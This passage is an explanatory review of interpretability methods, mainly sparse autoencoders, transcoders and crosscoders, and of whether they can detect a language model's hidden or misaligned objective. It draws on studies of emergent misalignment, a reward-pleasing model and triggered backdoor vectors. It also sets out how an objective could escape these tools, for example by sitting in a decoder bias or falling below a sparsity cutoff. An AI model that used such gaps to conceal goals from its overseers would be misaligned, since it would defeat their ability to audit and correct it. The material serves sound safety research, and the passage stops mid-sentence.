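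In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, as reinforcement learning improved its performance on mathematics problems. They trained one sparse autoencoder on activations from before, during and after this training to track the same features throughout. Most of the change involved about ten features. The ones that became more active represented things like arithmetic operators, the edges of formulas and breaks between steps. None of the features they labelled appeared to represent a goal of getting the right answer.

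Adding the amplified directions to the original model raised the share of answers that were both correct and in the required format from 5.0% to 19.2%, compared with 17.5% for the trained model. The share that were correct in any format changed much less. The model therefore first learned mostly how to format answers so that the grader would accept them, which it could do without a new representation of its objective. Another 2,000 steps of training also improved its reasoning.

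This isn't a strong test of whether reward can create a goal feature. The original model already tried to answer mathematics questions, so there was little need for training to add that objective. A stronger test would reward the model for something it had no prior tendency to do and no existing concept of.

### Whether a character trait is an objective

Researchers at OpenAI found that training had made some features more active, with much more dramatic effects. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice in one area at a time, such as health or car maintenance. The models became malicious in unrelated conversations. When a user asked how to make a quick buck, for example, one suggested selling counterfeit goods.

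The researchers compared the activity of 2.1 million latents before and after fine-tuning. They took the thousand whose activity had increased most and tested which could produce or suppress the malicious behaviour. The latent with the strongest effect, which they called the "toxic persona", is active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Several others were related to sarcasm. Turning up the toxic persona latent made the original GPT-4o behave maliciously, and turning it down in the fine-tuned models suppressed that behaviour. The increase in its activity also perfectly separated the malicious models from the others.

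The effect also appeared without examples to imitate. Wang and colleagues trained another model, o3-mini, by reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded wrong answers, and it too became malicious. A score carries far less information than a full written answer, so they suspect that the training draws on a representation the model already had.

The toxic persona latent may represent a trait rather than an objective, although it looks much like a standing objective that training has switched on. An objective specifies something to achieve, while a trait can affect behaviour without specifying any goal. For example, someone who wants a stranger's savings will flatter, threaten or wait, depending on what works, whereas a merely spiteful person may insult the stranger and gain nothing. Turning up the latent produced answers in the style of a comically evil character, which is closer to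 spite than to a plan. To show that the latent represents an objective, researchers would need to find an outcome that the model keeps pursuing by different means when they block the obvious one.

The latent also does not account for much of what the fine-tuned models did. Turning it up made GPT-4o recommend illegal acts 54% of the time on prompts that tested for this, but caused no factual errors on prompts that tested for those. Models fine-tuned on obviously wrong advice gave factually incorrect answers 84–92% of the time. No single latent reproduced the full pattern of any fine-tuned model.

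A trait may instead give rise to an objective. A language model has learned a great deal about how villains behave and what they want, so activating a villain character could lead the model to pursue a villain's aims. This would fit Gilg and colleagues' finding that a prompt to play an evil character reversed how Gemma-3-27B rated harmful and harmless tasks. On this picture, the activations represent which character the model is playing, much as the thermostat's dial represents the temperature, and the weights determine what that character would pursue. Fine-tuning could then change a model's objective by changing which character it plays by default, without building a new goal.

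The reward-pleasing model partly fits this account. Training had attached the objective to the Assistant character, and the model's concept of the biases became active along with that character. A tool that identified only which character the model was playing might therefore detect nothing unusual.

### Reading preferences from activations

If a model's standing objective is hard to find directly, its preferences might be easier, because they vary with the options on offer. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the right to own property. They then gave each outcome x an average value μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and chose these numbers so as to predict the choices by the formula

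P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two outcomes have average values of 1 and 0, and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the better one Φ(1), or about 84%, of the time.

No assignment of values to outcomes can account for a model's preferences if it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. These cycles became rarer in larger models, falling below 1% of the triples tested. Linear probes could also predict an outcome's value from a model's activations as it processed a description of that outcome alone. In larger models, the probes' values predicted the model's choices nearly as well as values fitted to the choices directly.

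Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as evidence that language models represent utilities. But a probe could succeed by detecting what an outcome is about. If a model always prefers outcomes that save lives, a probe that detects lives being saved will predict the model's preferences, even if the model never computes a utility.

Gilg and colleagues tested this explanation with a text-embedding model, a separate network that turns a text into a list of numbers (an embedding) reflecting its content. Probes on Gemma's activations predicted its preferences better than probes on the embeddings did. The size of the difference matters, since content alone predicts the preferences fairly well. The embedding probes did almost as well as a probe on the version of Gemma before chat training. A commenter had suggested this stronger comparison in an online discussion of an earlier version of the work,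 *models have linear representations of what tasks they like*.

The better evidence comes from changing the model's preferences while keeping the tasks the same. The researchers gave Gemma a ten-sentence description of a character to play and changed only one sentence, which said that the character liked or disliked something. Out of 50 tasks, the one that matched the changed interest showed the largest shift in the probe's score in 36 of 40 comparisons. A probe that responded only to the content of the task would have shown no shift.

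Like the direction for progress that Jiang and colleagues found, these scores don't reveal the model's objective. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu and Yuksekgonul, 2026) describes "value neurons", whose activations predict how much reward a model is likely to get from its current position. These don't reveal the objective either. Researchers could learn something about it by recording which situations raise such a score, but they would have to infer it from many cases rather than read it from a single activation.

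The preferences in the Gemma experiments came from a prompt, so it isn't surprising that the activations carried them. Preferences that training has put into the weights are a harder test, and the results conflict. Gilg and colleagues applied a probe trained on Llama-3.1-8B to eleven versions of the model that others had fine-tuned to have different characters. For all eleven, the probe predicted the new preferences better than the original model's preferences did. But probes trained on Qwen-3.5-122B and on a version fine-tuned to be a sadist had essentially no ability to predict each other's preferences. Editing activations along the probe's direction also didn't control the original Qwen's choices the way it had controlled Gemma's. Larger models may keep the preferences of different characters more separate, in which case a probe that works on a model before training could miss the objective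 that training adds.

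## What sparse autoencoders would show of an objective

Most experiments so far have tested for something that researchers chose in advance, such as a cheese square or a preference between tasks. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its directions from activations without labels, so researchers who read through its list of latents could in principle find an objective that nobody had thought of. But SAE training favours latents for things that are present only some of the time, and a standing objective may always be present.

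### How an SAE breaks up an activation

An SAE is a small network with two layers. The first, the *encoder*, takes an activation x (here, the whole list of numbers at one place in the network) and computes a strength for each latent i:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + aᵢ)

The weights eᵢ determine what the latent responds to, and its bias aᵢ shifts the point at which it becomes active. The second layer, the *decoder*, multiplies each latent's direction dᵢ by its strength and adds the results to a fixed vector b, the *decoder bias*:

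x̂ = b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

Training adjusts all these weights and biases to make the following as small as possible on average:

|x − x̂|² + λ(f₁(x) + f₂(x) + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which pushes most strengths to zero and is weighted by λ. Every direction has length 1, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by lengthening the directions and shrinking the strengths. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues describe this as the baseline design in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*. They treat b as a centring term, so the latents describe how each activation differs from that centre. The penalty does not apply to b.

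*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) trained SAEs on activations from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic language model. The largest SAE had about 34 million latents, but on average fewer than 300 were active on each token (a word or part of a word).

"Scaling Monosemanticity" uses two kinds of evidence to identify what a latent stands for. The concept should reliably be present in the text whenever the latent is active, and changing the latent's strength should change the model's behaviour in a matching way. The paper reports latents for the Golden Gate Bridge, errors in code, deception and power-seeking, among others. It cautions against reading too much into the last two, since a model can represent the concept of lying without telling lies.

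The first kind of evidence is weak without the second. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. They had a separate language model describe what activated each latent, then tested how well the descriptions identified the tokens that activated it. In many settings, the descriptions worked about as well for the random copies, which had learned nothing. In later layers, however, the trained models' latents responded to a wider variety of tokens, while the random copies' latents still responded to only one or a few.

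### Why a constant objective gets no latent

Suppose a network's objective adds the vector 3v to every activation at some layer, where v is a unit vector. An SAE could reconstruct this with a latent that has direction v and strength 3, which would add 3λ to the penalty on every token. It could also include 3v in the decoder bias. Training favours the bias because it gives the same reconstruction and adds nothing to the penalty.

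The same argument applies if the strength varies but never reaches zero. Suppose a latent's strength ranges from 3 to 5. Subtracting 3 from its encoder bias and adding 3v to the decoder bias b, where v is the latent's decoder direction, leaves every reconstruction unchanged and lowers the sparsity penalty by 3λ per token. The latent now ranges from 0 to 2, so it shows only how the strength varies. If its strength was always 3, it is now always zero, and someone reading the active latents would see no sign of the objective.

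Looking at b directly wouldn't show which part of it came from the objective, because b is the sum of everything that stays the same across inputs.

The usual measure of an SAE's quality wouldn't reveal the omission either. It compares the reconstruction error with the variance of the activations, which is how widely they spread around their average, and a constant adds nothing to the variance. The measure can also hide problems with things that do vary. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports that a single direction accounts for 70–99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of the language models it examined. The paper's SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance overall but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. A faint signal of an objective could easily be in that unexplained part.

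A TopK SAE has no penalty on strength and instead keeps only the k strongest latents on each token, with k often around 64. A constant latent would take up one of the k places on every token, so there is still a reason to move it into the bias, but it would take up only one place whether the vector has length 3 or 300.

The type of SAE also affects how a strong, varying signal is represented. Delisle and Tan found that TopK SAEs rebuild the dominant direction from a different set of latents in each training run. In the worst-affected models, including GPT-2, more than 40 of the 50 latents that mattered most to the model's predictions had no match in another run. When they added a penalty on strength for GPT-2, the share with a match rose from 6.4% to 94.9%. So even if a signal of the objective varies, a researcher might need to train several SAEs to know whether a latent reflects the network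 or an accident of the SAE's training.

A latent can be active on many tokens as long as its strength varies. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied latents that are active on more than a tenth of tokens. Some track position in a sentence or paragraph, and others relate to how uncertain the model is about the next word. When the researchers removed these latents' directions from the activations and trained a new SAE, it learned almost no such latents, so the dense latents seem to reflect something in the model rather than a quirk of SAE training.

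Other latents seem to track the topics of whatever text the model is reading. One pair in Gemma 2 2B appeared to distinguish facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Strengthening one latent of such a pair often moved the model's continuation toward the matching topic in that text. When a judge compared the continuation with examples from the same text, it couldn't tell which latent the continuation matched in 2–5% of cases. But when the examples came only from other texts, it couldn't tell in 53–80% of cases.

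A network could similarly store its situational target as "whatever I am pursuing now". The autoencoder would have a latent for it, but a researcher who tried to label that latent from the examples that activate it most strongly, across many texts, might see nothing in common among them and dismiss it.

### An objective that appears only in conversation

A standing objective needn't be constant across everything a language model reads. Suppose a model adds 3v only in conversations, and conversations make up a share p of the text used to train the SAE. If the bias contains c times v, and a latent for v has strength s in conversations, the average loss from this direction is

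p[(3 − c − s)² + λs] + (1 − p)c².

The first part is the loss in conversations and the second is the loss elsewhere. Minimising it gives

s = 3 − λ/(2(1 − p)) and c = λp/(2(1 − p)).

When conversations make up more than half the text, the SAE can do better by putting most of 3v in the bias and using a latent with direction −v to cancel it in the rest of the text. The table gives the best solutions for λ = 1.

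| Share of conversations (p) | When the latent is active | Strength of the latent | Amount of v in the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | in conversations | 2.49 | 0.01 |
| 20% | in conversations | 2.38 | 0.13 |
| 80% | outside conversations | 2.38 | 2.88 |
| 100% | never | none | 3.00 |

When the text is mixed, the objective varies again and can have a latent. But if most of the text is conversation, the latent is active only where the objective is absent. A researcher would probably label it "web page" or "not a conversation" and have no reason to connect it with the model's objective.

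Even when conversations are rare, the latent's strength falls short of 3, because lowering it slightly reduces the penalty more than it increases the error. *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs* derives this effect and points out that a weak enough feature gets no latent. With the loss used here, the cutoff for a rare feature is λ/2. Templeton and colleagues set λ to 5, after scaling the activations so that their average squared length equalled the number of dimensions. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, a typical activation would then have a length of about 64, and a rare feature would need a strength of more than 2.5, about 4% of that length, to get a latent. A slight but persistent push toward some goal could fall below the cutoff.

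The latents an SAE learns depend on its training text. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reports that SAEs trained on ordinary text generally lack good latents for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on text formatted as conversations have them. An SAE can also learn a latent for a concept because its training text discusses that concept. The reward-pleasing model's bias feature probably got its latent this way, since the SAE was trained on documents about the biases but not on conversations.

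Even an objective that varies, and so can't be represented by the SAE's bias alone, can be hard to see if it usually occurs with something more specific. *A is for Absorption* (2024) describes *feature absorption*, a failure that can occur when one feature implies another. For example, a latent for words beginning with "e" may not activate on "elephant", because the latent for elephants already includes that information. If a model's habit of adding code blocks always came with a general objective of impressing graders, the latent for the habit could include the objective, and the latent for impressing graders would not activate in those cases.

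### Comparing a model with its earlier self

If researchers have a version of the model without the objective, they can use subtraction to recover a constant that an SAE would put in its bias, without training an SAE. Let m be the average activation of the original model, and suppose that fine-tuning adds 3v to every activation. The new average is m + 3v, so subtracting m cancels what the two models share and leaves 3v.

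Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, tried this on 33 fine-tuned models, built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from made-up documents, six had trained on bad advice, six had learned to hide a secret word in a guessing game, and one had acquired a preference for cats after training only on sequences of numbers. They ran each fine-tuned model and its original on 10,000 samples of ordinary text, chosen without regard to the fine-tuning. They then averaged the difference between the two models' middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens.

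To read the resulting vectors, the researchers inserted them into a prompt that leads a model to repeat a word, and looked at which words came out. Depending on the type of model, 20–80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning. They also magnified the difference and added it to the model's activations as it generated text. When they asked the cat-loving model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its answer included "a cozy cat coffee".

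They then gave these activation results to GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each model had been trained on. With the results and five questions to the models, GPT-5 identified the general subject 91% of the time. Without the results, it did so 39% of the time, even with 50 questions. It got most of the details right in 30% of cases with the results and 1% without them.

Minder and colleagues also tested whether the difference affected the models' predictions. In three models, they replaced the activations along this direction with the original model's. All three got worse at predicting their fine-tuning documents, and two got better at predicting ordinary text. This suggests that the models had overfitted. Because every training document concerned the same subject, a model could improve by always representing that subject, and nothing in the training penalized doing so on other text.

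This is good evidence that subtracting averages can reveal what an SAE's bias would hide. It's weaker evidence about objectives, because most of these models had learned facts, and representing a subject isn't the same as pursuing a goal. The cat-loving model and the models trained on bad advice are closer to having a goal.

The traces also depended on how narrow the training was. When the researchers mixed in as much ordinary text as fine-tuning text, GPT-5 could no longer reliably identify even the general subject of the fine-tuning. Some models also learned the false facts less well, which may explain part of the change. But training on mixed text also favors a tendency that appears only on some inputs, since a constant one would worsen the model's predictions on the ordinary text. Such a conditional tendency would disappear from an average over unrelated text, but an SAE might have a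 latent for it. Researchers could also average over the inputs where the tendency appears, if they knew which those were.

Broad training, such as the kind that turns a text predictor into a chat model, left little or no detectable trace. An objective that a model picked up by accident in a company's ordinary training would probably resemble this case more than the cases of narrow training.

Some fine-tuning amounts to adding a single vector. In the experiments described earlier on small corrections to a model's weights, Wang and colleagues recorded the vectors that a correction to one layer of Gemma 3 12B added at 40 tokens. Half the tokens came from a training example and half from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Almost all the vectors lay along the same line.

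Such a vector may be hard to interpret even after someone finds it. When the model had learned to make safe choices, the words closest to the vector included "cautious" and "lowering", along with words for reduction in several other languages. The vectors for other tasks had no obvious meaning. When Wang and colleagues trained vectors from scratch to teach the model the same mathematical function, different training runs produced vectors that were not very similar. A researcher who expected only one correct direction for a learned tendency could therefore find one that works and fail to recognise it.

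A constant vector can also produce behaviour that depends on the prompt. Wang and colleagues trained one that made the model make risky choices only when the prompt contained a trigger. Their preliminary explanation is that the vector changes what the attention heads respond to when the model processes the last token, so that they pick up the trigger if there is one. Subtracting averages would reveal this vector, but a researcher would have to study the rest of the network to learn when it affects behaviour.

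The effect of other fine-tuning depends more on the input. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) describes an extremely small correction that gave Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct 73–90% of the reasoning improvement from full training. Wherever it is applied in the network, this kind of correction adds a vector whose direction is fixed but whose strength depends on the input. Adding the directions at a constant strength had little noticeable effect until they were more than 50 times the size of normal activations, at which point the model mostly started backtracking. An average can miss what matters about a signal if its effect depends partly on when it is active.

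All these comparisons need a reference model that lacks the objective but is otherwise similar. It doesn't have to be the immediate predecessor, since Minder and colleagues could still identify false facts by comparing fine-tuned chat models with versions from before any chat training. But there may be no such reference if the objective developed gradually alongside the network's other abilities, as with the maze-solving mouse. An early copy of that network would lack both the goal and the ability to navigate, so the difference between the averages would reflect both.

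### Features of the activations and features of the model

An SAE might also describe a network's activations clearly, but in terms that differ from how the network uses them. Two interpretability researchers made this argument in a 2025 online post, distinguishing *features of the activations*, which help describe patterns in one layer's activity, from *features of the model*, which the model uses in its computations. They argue that methods that study each layer's activations in isolation are likely to find the first kind.

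Data contains patterns that a network ignores, and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) could learn them anyway. If every input happens to lie on some complicated curve, the activations will lie on a curve too, even if the network treats the inputs as unrelated. An SAE could then learn latents for segments of that curve, although they play no part in the network's decisions. Heap and colleagues' random networks are an extreme case, since everything interpretable in them came from the text or the architecture.

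Another reason is that the sparsest description may not be the one the network uses. The post's example is coloured shapes, but it adapts easily to goals. Suppose an agent can seek or avoid either cheese or a gem, and the network represents these two choices along perpendicular directions of length 1. An SAE with separate latents for "seek", "avoid", "cheese" and "gem" needs two of them at a time, for a sparsity penalty of 2λ. A single "seek cheese" latent can replace two of them, and its penalty is only about 1.41λ because the two directions together have a length of √2. The SAE will therefore tend to learn four combined latents. Someone who read them would think the network had four separate goals, and might overlook the single control that switches it from seeking to avoiding.

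In another of the post's examples, ten hidden units together approximate x². The next layer uses only one combination of the ten, but that combination can't be identified from the units' activations alone. An SAE trained on those activations would probably find other directions.

The star-seeking planner has the same problem in a form that bears directly on objectives. Its evaluation function can compute distances with four hidden units:

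ReLU(mouse x − star x), ReLU(star x − mouse x), ReLU(mouse y − star y), ReLU(star y − mouse y)

With the mouse at (3, 4) and the star at (5, 1), the hidden units give 0, 2, 3 and 0. The output weights are all −1, so the score is −5. If we change them to +1, the score becomes 5 and the planner moves the mouse away from the star, but the hidden units give the same values as before. An SAE trained on these units over the same set of positions would therefore be identical for the two planners. Its latents, such as "star to the right", would be accurate and both planners would use them, but the difference between seeking the star and avoiding it is entirely in the output weights.

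An SAE trained on the score itself would show a difference between the two planners, because the score rises as the mouse gets nearer in one and falls in the other. A researcher would still have to know that each planner picks the plan with the highest score to infer its objective from this difference.

One reader of the post objected that researchers can change a latent's strength and see whether the network's behaviour changes as expected, which should expose patterns that the network ignores. Another argued that "red square" and "red" plus "square" are both fair translations of what a network represents, and that knowing which concepts it represents would already be a great achievement, whatever structure it uses. Researchers could then work out that structure from the later layers. A co-author replied that the same defence works for the raw units, which contain all the information with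 no error, and that a method has not found the features if researchers must still work them out from the later computation.

Another objection was that weights without data aren't enough to judge whether a network is safe. A network that sorts A from B may be harmless or dangerous depending on what A and B are, and we may not be able to tell which from its weights. This seems right, and it's a reason to study activations and weights together.

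The authors agreed that their argument wasn't decisive, and said this was why they hadn't called the approach doomed. The objections address false discoveries of an objective better than missed ones, because changing a latent can show that the network doesn't use it, but nobody can run that test on an objective that has no latent.

### What a complete list of features could guarantee

Some researchers have hoped to make AI systems safe by listing all their features and checking that none is dangerous, an approach called *enumerative safety*. The essay that compared a network's objective to a bacterium's pursuit of fitness argues that this plan depends on the strong feature hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, directions in activation space account for everything a network computes, and each direction has a single meaning that people can understand. The essay accepts the weaker claim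 that networks represent many things as directions, citing considerable evidence for it.

The guarantee would hold only if the list included a feature for any dangerous objective the network had. Even a perfect list of everything the activations represent would leave out a tacit objective, like getting its queen out early in the case of Dennett's chess program. An explicit objective could also be missing if its representation was constant across inputs and the SAE had put it in the bias.

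A longer list wouldn't solve either problem. Templeton and colleagues acknowledged that even their 34 million latents were incomplete, and a larger SAE wouldn't necessarily fill the gaps. The essay points out that an SAE with enough latents could assign one to each training example, which would let it reconstruct the data without explaining it. It might also memorise combinations, using nine latents for the pairings of three colours with three shapes when six would do, one for each colour and each shape.

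Current SAEs are far from finding all of a network's features. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from an SAE with 16 million latents, its performance fell to that of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. The Kempner Institute's *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* adds that each type of SAE has built-in assumptions about how concepts are arranged, which affect which concepts it can recover. SAEs of different types could therefore miss different concepts, and agreement between two of the same type wouldn't show that they had found everything.

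Searching for particular worrying features doesn't require any of these assumptions. When researchers at OpenAI found the "toxic persona" latent and used it to turn malicious behaviour on and off, it didn't matter how many other features they had missed. A single latent with a demonstrated effect can be good evidence that something is wrong. Finding no such latent is much weaker evidence that everything is fine, and how much weaker depends on how likely the objective was to have one.

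The essay persuaded at least one reader that agents probably represent their goals tacitly, which would make them much harder to interpret. Another reader asked how anyone could tell a false hypothesis from a true one whose features people can't understand. The essay's author suggested looking for a part of a network that clearly does a job but that no set of directions describes well.

In a later review, the author wrote that the essay's general argument was correct and should have been more confident, and that "the strong feature hypothesis is wrong" would have been a better title. The author thinks the regress argument refutes any version of the hypothesis that requires each feature to have a meaning of its own, because if a network understands a concept by activating a feature for it, something still has to explain how the feature gets its meaning. According to the review, the hypothesis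 was once very influential among interpretability researchers but is much less so now. People still find SAEs valuable for exploring and debugging networks, though the author considers it an open question whether they are worth developing.

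## What transcoders and crosscoders would show of an objective

An SAE can't distinguish the star-seeking planner from the star-avoiding one, because they differ only in what the next step does with their hidden activations. A *transcoder* is a dictionary trained to predict the output of such a step, so it could show the difference. A *crosscoder* uses one dictionary for two models, so researchers can look for features that one model has and the other lacks.

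### A dictionary that imitates a layer

Each layer of a typical language model has attention heads followed by a *multilayer perceptron* (MLP), a small network that processes each token's activations separately. The heads and the MLP both add their output to a running total, the *residual stream*, which later parts of the model use as input.

Let x be the MLP's input at one token and y its output. The transcoder that Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) describe in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* computes the strength of each latent just as an SAE does:

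fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + aᵢ)

It then uses the latents to estimate the output:

ŷ = b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

Training makes the following as small as possible on average:

|y − ŷ|² + λ(f₁(x) + f₂(x) + …)

An SAE would have x in place of y. In a transcoder, eᵢ determines which inputs activate latent i and dᵢ is what the latent adds to the layer's output, and the two can be quite different. For example, a latent could respond to the word "Copenhagen" and add information about Denmark.

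For the planners, a transcoder would predict the score from the coordinates. One planner's score is always the negative of the other's, so no single transcoder could be accurate for both.

Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders on three language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. Replacing an MLP with its transcoder worsened the model's predictions no more than using an SAE with as many active latents per token. They also tried to interpret 50 random latents of each kind without knowing which were which, and found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder's and 38 of the SAE's.

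Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a *cross-layer transcoder*, in which each latent takes its input at one layer but can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. Each latent therefore has a separate direction for each of those layers. If dᵢ^ℓ is latent i's direction for layer ℓ, the prediction for that layer is

ŷ^ℓ = the sum of fᵢdᵢ^ℓ over all latents in layers up to ℓ.

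The loss adds up the squared errors |y^ℓ − ŷ^ℓ|² for all layers, plus a penalty for each latent of

λ tanh(c|Dᵢ|fᵢ),

where c is a constant and Dᵢ is the single long list of numbers made by joining all the latent's directions end to end. The function tanh levels off at 1, so a latent that is already strongly active costs little more if it gets stronger.

A cross-layer transcoder uses fewer latents when several layers in a row strengthen the same concept. On a prompt about capital cities, separate transcoders for each layer produced a seven-step chain made up entirely of Copenhagen latents. The cross-layer transcoder reduced this chain to latents in the first layer.

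### How one latent affects another

Suppose latent i is in an early layer and latent j in a later one. When i is active, it adds fᵢdᵢ to the residual stream, and j responds to the residual stream through eⱼ. Latent i therefore contributes

fᵢ(x) × (dᵢ · eⱼ)

to the sum that determines j's strength. The strength fᵢ(x) depends on the input, but dᵢ · eⱼ does not, because it comes entirely from the trained dictionaries. If this connection is 0.5, then i raises the sum by 2 when its strength is 4 and by nothing when it is inactive, but the connection is 0.5 in both cases. In a cross-layer transcoder, the sum of i's directions for all the layers before j's takes the place of dᵢ.

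SAEs don't provide fixed connections like these across an MLP. A latent before the MLP affects one after it through many nonlinear hidden units, so the effect changes from input to input. An experiment on one text might show that a latent for Polish surnames activates some later latent, but not whether English surnames would activate it too.

Dunefsky and colleagues tested how much they could learn by tracing connections. They picked a random latent in GPT-2 small and tried to work out what it responds to without reading any text that activated it. They traced its inputs back to latents for semicolons, surnames, years and an opening bracket, and guessed that it responds to semicolons in academic citations. They then read the text and found the guess was correct. Their evidence included how strongly the latents activated on the hidden texts, as well as the fixed connections.

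### An objective as a pattern of connections

A rule can appear in the connections even if no latent represents it. Given "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", GPT-2 small predicts a year after 1737. Dunefsky and colleagues found latents that each respond to starting years in some range and make later years more likely. A handful of latents reproduced most of the model's performance. None of the main ones seems to represent the rule that wars end after they begin. That rule lies in how the starting years each latent responds to match up with the ending years it makes more likely.

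A standing objective could take the same form. Imagine an assistant that has learned to keep people talking, and suppose a transcoder finds these connections:

| Latent active when the user… | Connected to a latent that makes the model… |
|---|---|
| says goodbye | ask a question |
| has received a full answer | offer a related topic |
| mentions another website | cast doubt on that website |
| seems bored | change the subject |

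There is no latent for prolonging conversations. An SAE might find all eight of these latents, each harmless on its own, but it would also find them in an assistant that connected them differently. By showing how the latents connect, the transcoder could reveal a tacit objective that a list of features would leave out.

Such a pattern is easier to find if it passes through a hub. Ameisen and colleagues report that latents for harmful requests in general receive input from latents for many specific kinds of harm. An analyst who finds such a hub can follow its connections in both directions. The reward-pleasing model's concept of its graders' biases offered a similar starting point. The assistant in the table has no hub, so an analyst would have to notice the four connections among all the others, and a transcoder with ten million latents has about 50 trillion pairs of latents.

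The analyst would also have to group latents that do much the same thing. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no latent that was active on all of them. "Ask a question" might likewise be split across dozens of latents, each for a different context, and the pattern would be hard to see until someone grouped them.

An analyst can't read an objective directly from even a correctly grouped table. The analyst has to add the fact that questions keep people talking, much as someone following Cummins's directions has to supply the streets. Other descriptions may also fit the table, since a merely sociable assistant might ask a question when someone says goodbye. To distinguish it from an assistant that aims to prolong conversations, the analyst could look for cases where the two would behave differently, such as when a user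 says they badly need to sleep.

An analyst choosing from trillions of connections could probably find four that fit almost any explanation. The evidence would be much stronger if the analyst predicted other connections before looking for them, then confirmed by experiment that they affect what the model does.

### Where the connections mislead

An attention head selects which earlier tokens to draw on and copies information from them. Dunefsky et al. and Ameisen et al. can trace what a head copies, but both treat its selection as given. In one example from *Circuit Tracing*, a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after the word "Aunt". The method attributes the model's next word, "Sally", to the earlier "Sally", but doesn't explain that the model drew on this word because "Aunt" came before it. Similarly, when Claude 3.5 Haiku picked the correct year for the end of World War II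 from three options, the method showed that the model had chosen the option marked as correct, but not how the model determined which one was correct.

An objective could have much of its effect by influencing which information attention heads select. The coding model that Sen Sharma and colleagues studied used attention heads to retrieve its next sub-task from the prompt. A transcoder might show the effects of that sub-task without showing why the heads selected it.

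Connections calculated from weights alone also include *interference*, connections that appear in the weights but never affect what the model does. Interference arises because millions of directions can't all be perpendicular in a space with a few thousand dimensions. In 4,096 dimensions, the dot product of two random directions of length 1 is typically about 0.016 in size. The largest dot product between one latent and ten million random others will be about 0.08, and a genuine connection of 0.05 would rank behind roughly 7,000 accidental ones.

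Ameisen and colleagues ran into this problem with a latent for naming a game, since many of its strongest connections had no clear relation to games. They reduced the interference by multiplying each connection by

(average of fᵢfⱼ) / (average of fⱼ),

which is zero if the two latents are never active together. Many more of the top connections then made sense. But if one latent always prevents another from activating, those two are never active together either, so the correction also removes a connection that matters a great deal. A model that conceals its objective might rely on connections like that. The averages also depend on the sample of text, so a connection that matters only in rare situations may get almost no weight.

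A transcoder can also produce the right outputs through a different mechanism from the model's. Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLPs of an 18-layer model with their largest cross-layer transcoder for it. On a varied set of prompts, chosen to exclude easy predictions, the resulting model's most likely next token matched the original's half the time. To study a particular prompt, they add back the transcoder's errors so that the outputs match exactly, but the mechanisms may still differ. When they made the same change to the activations of both versions, the effects were fairly similar one layer later but differed more with each further layer.

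The sparsity penalty can encourage a transcoder to take a different route from the network's. Suppose a network computes an intermediate result in one layer and uses it to compute another result in a later layer. A transcoder that follows both steps needs two latents. If each has strength 1 and a direction of length 1, the quantities |Dᵢ|fᵢ add up to 2. A single early latent of strength 1 that supplies both results has two such directions, which have a length of √2, or about 1.41, when concatenated. If the early latent can predict both results, the penalty will tend to favour this shortcut.

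*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows the problem in a small network that computes a logical formula in two steps. The transcoder learned to go straight from the inputs to the final result. The paper also gives preliminary evidence from real language models, where cross-layer and ordinary transcoders sometimes suggested sharply different explanations of the same behaviour.

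This shortcut could make an explicit objective look tacit. Suppose a network represents a goal in its middle layers, and its later layers choose actions that serve this goal. A cross-layer transcoder might connect each situation directly to its action and leave out the goal. An analyst who finds a pattern with no hub, like the one in the table, should therefore check the middle layers by another method before concluding that the network does not represent the objective.

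### One dictionary for two models

Comparing the model with a version that lacks the objective could narrow the search. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced crosscoders in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, partly for this purpose. To compare models A and B, researchers run both on the same text and record their activations, xᴬ and xᴮ. Each latent has one strength, which depends on both models:

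fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢᴬ · xᴬ + eᵢᴮ · xᴮ + aᵢ)

But it has two directions, one for each model:

x̂ᴬ = bᴬ + f₁d₁ᴬ + f₂d₂ᴬ + …

x̂ᴮ = bᴮ + f₁d₁ᴮ + f₂d₂ᴮ + …

Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, give the loss as

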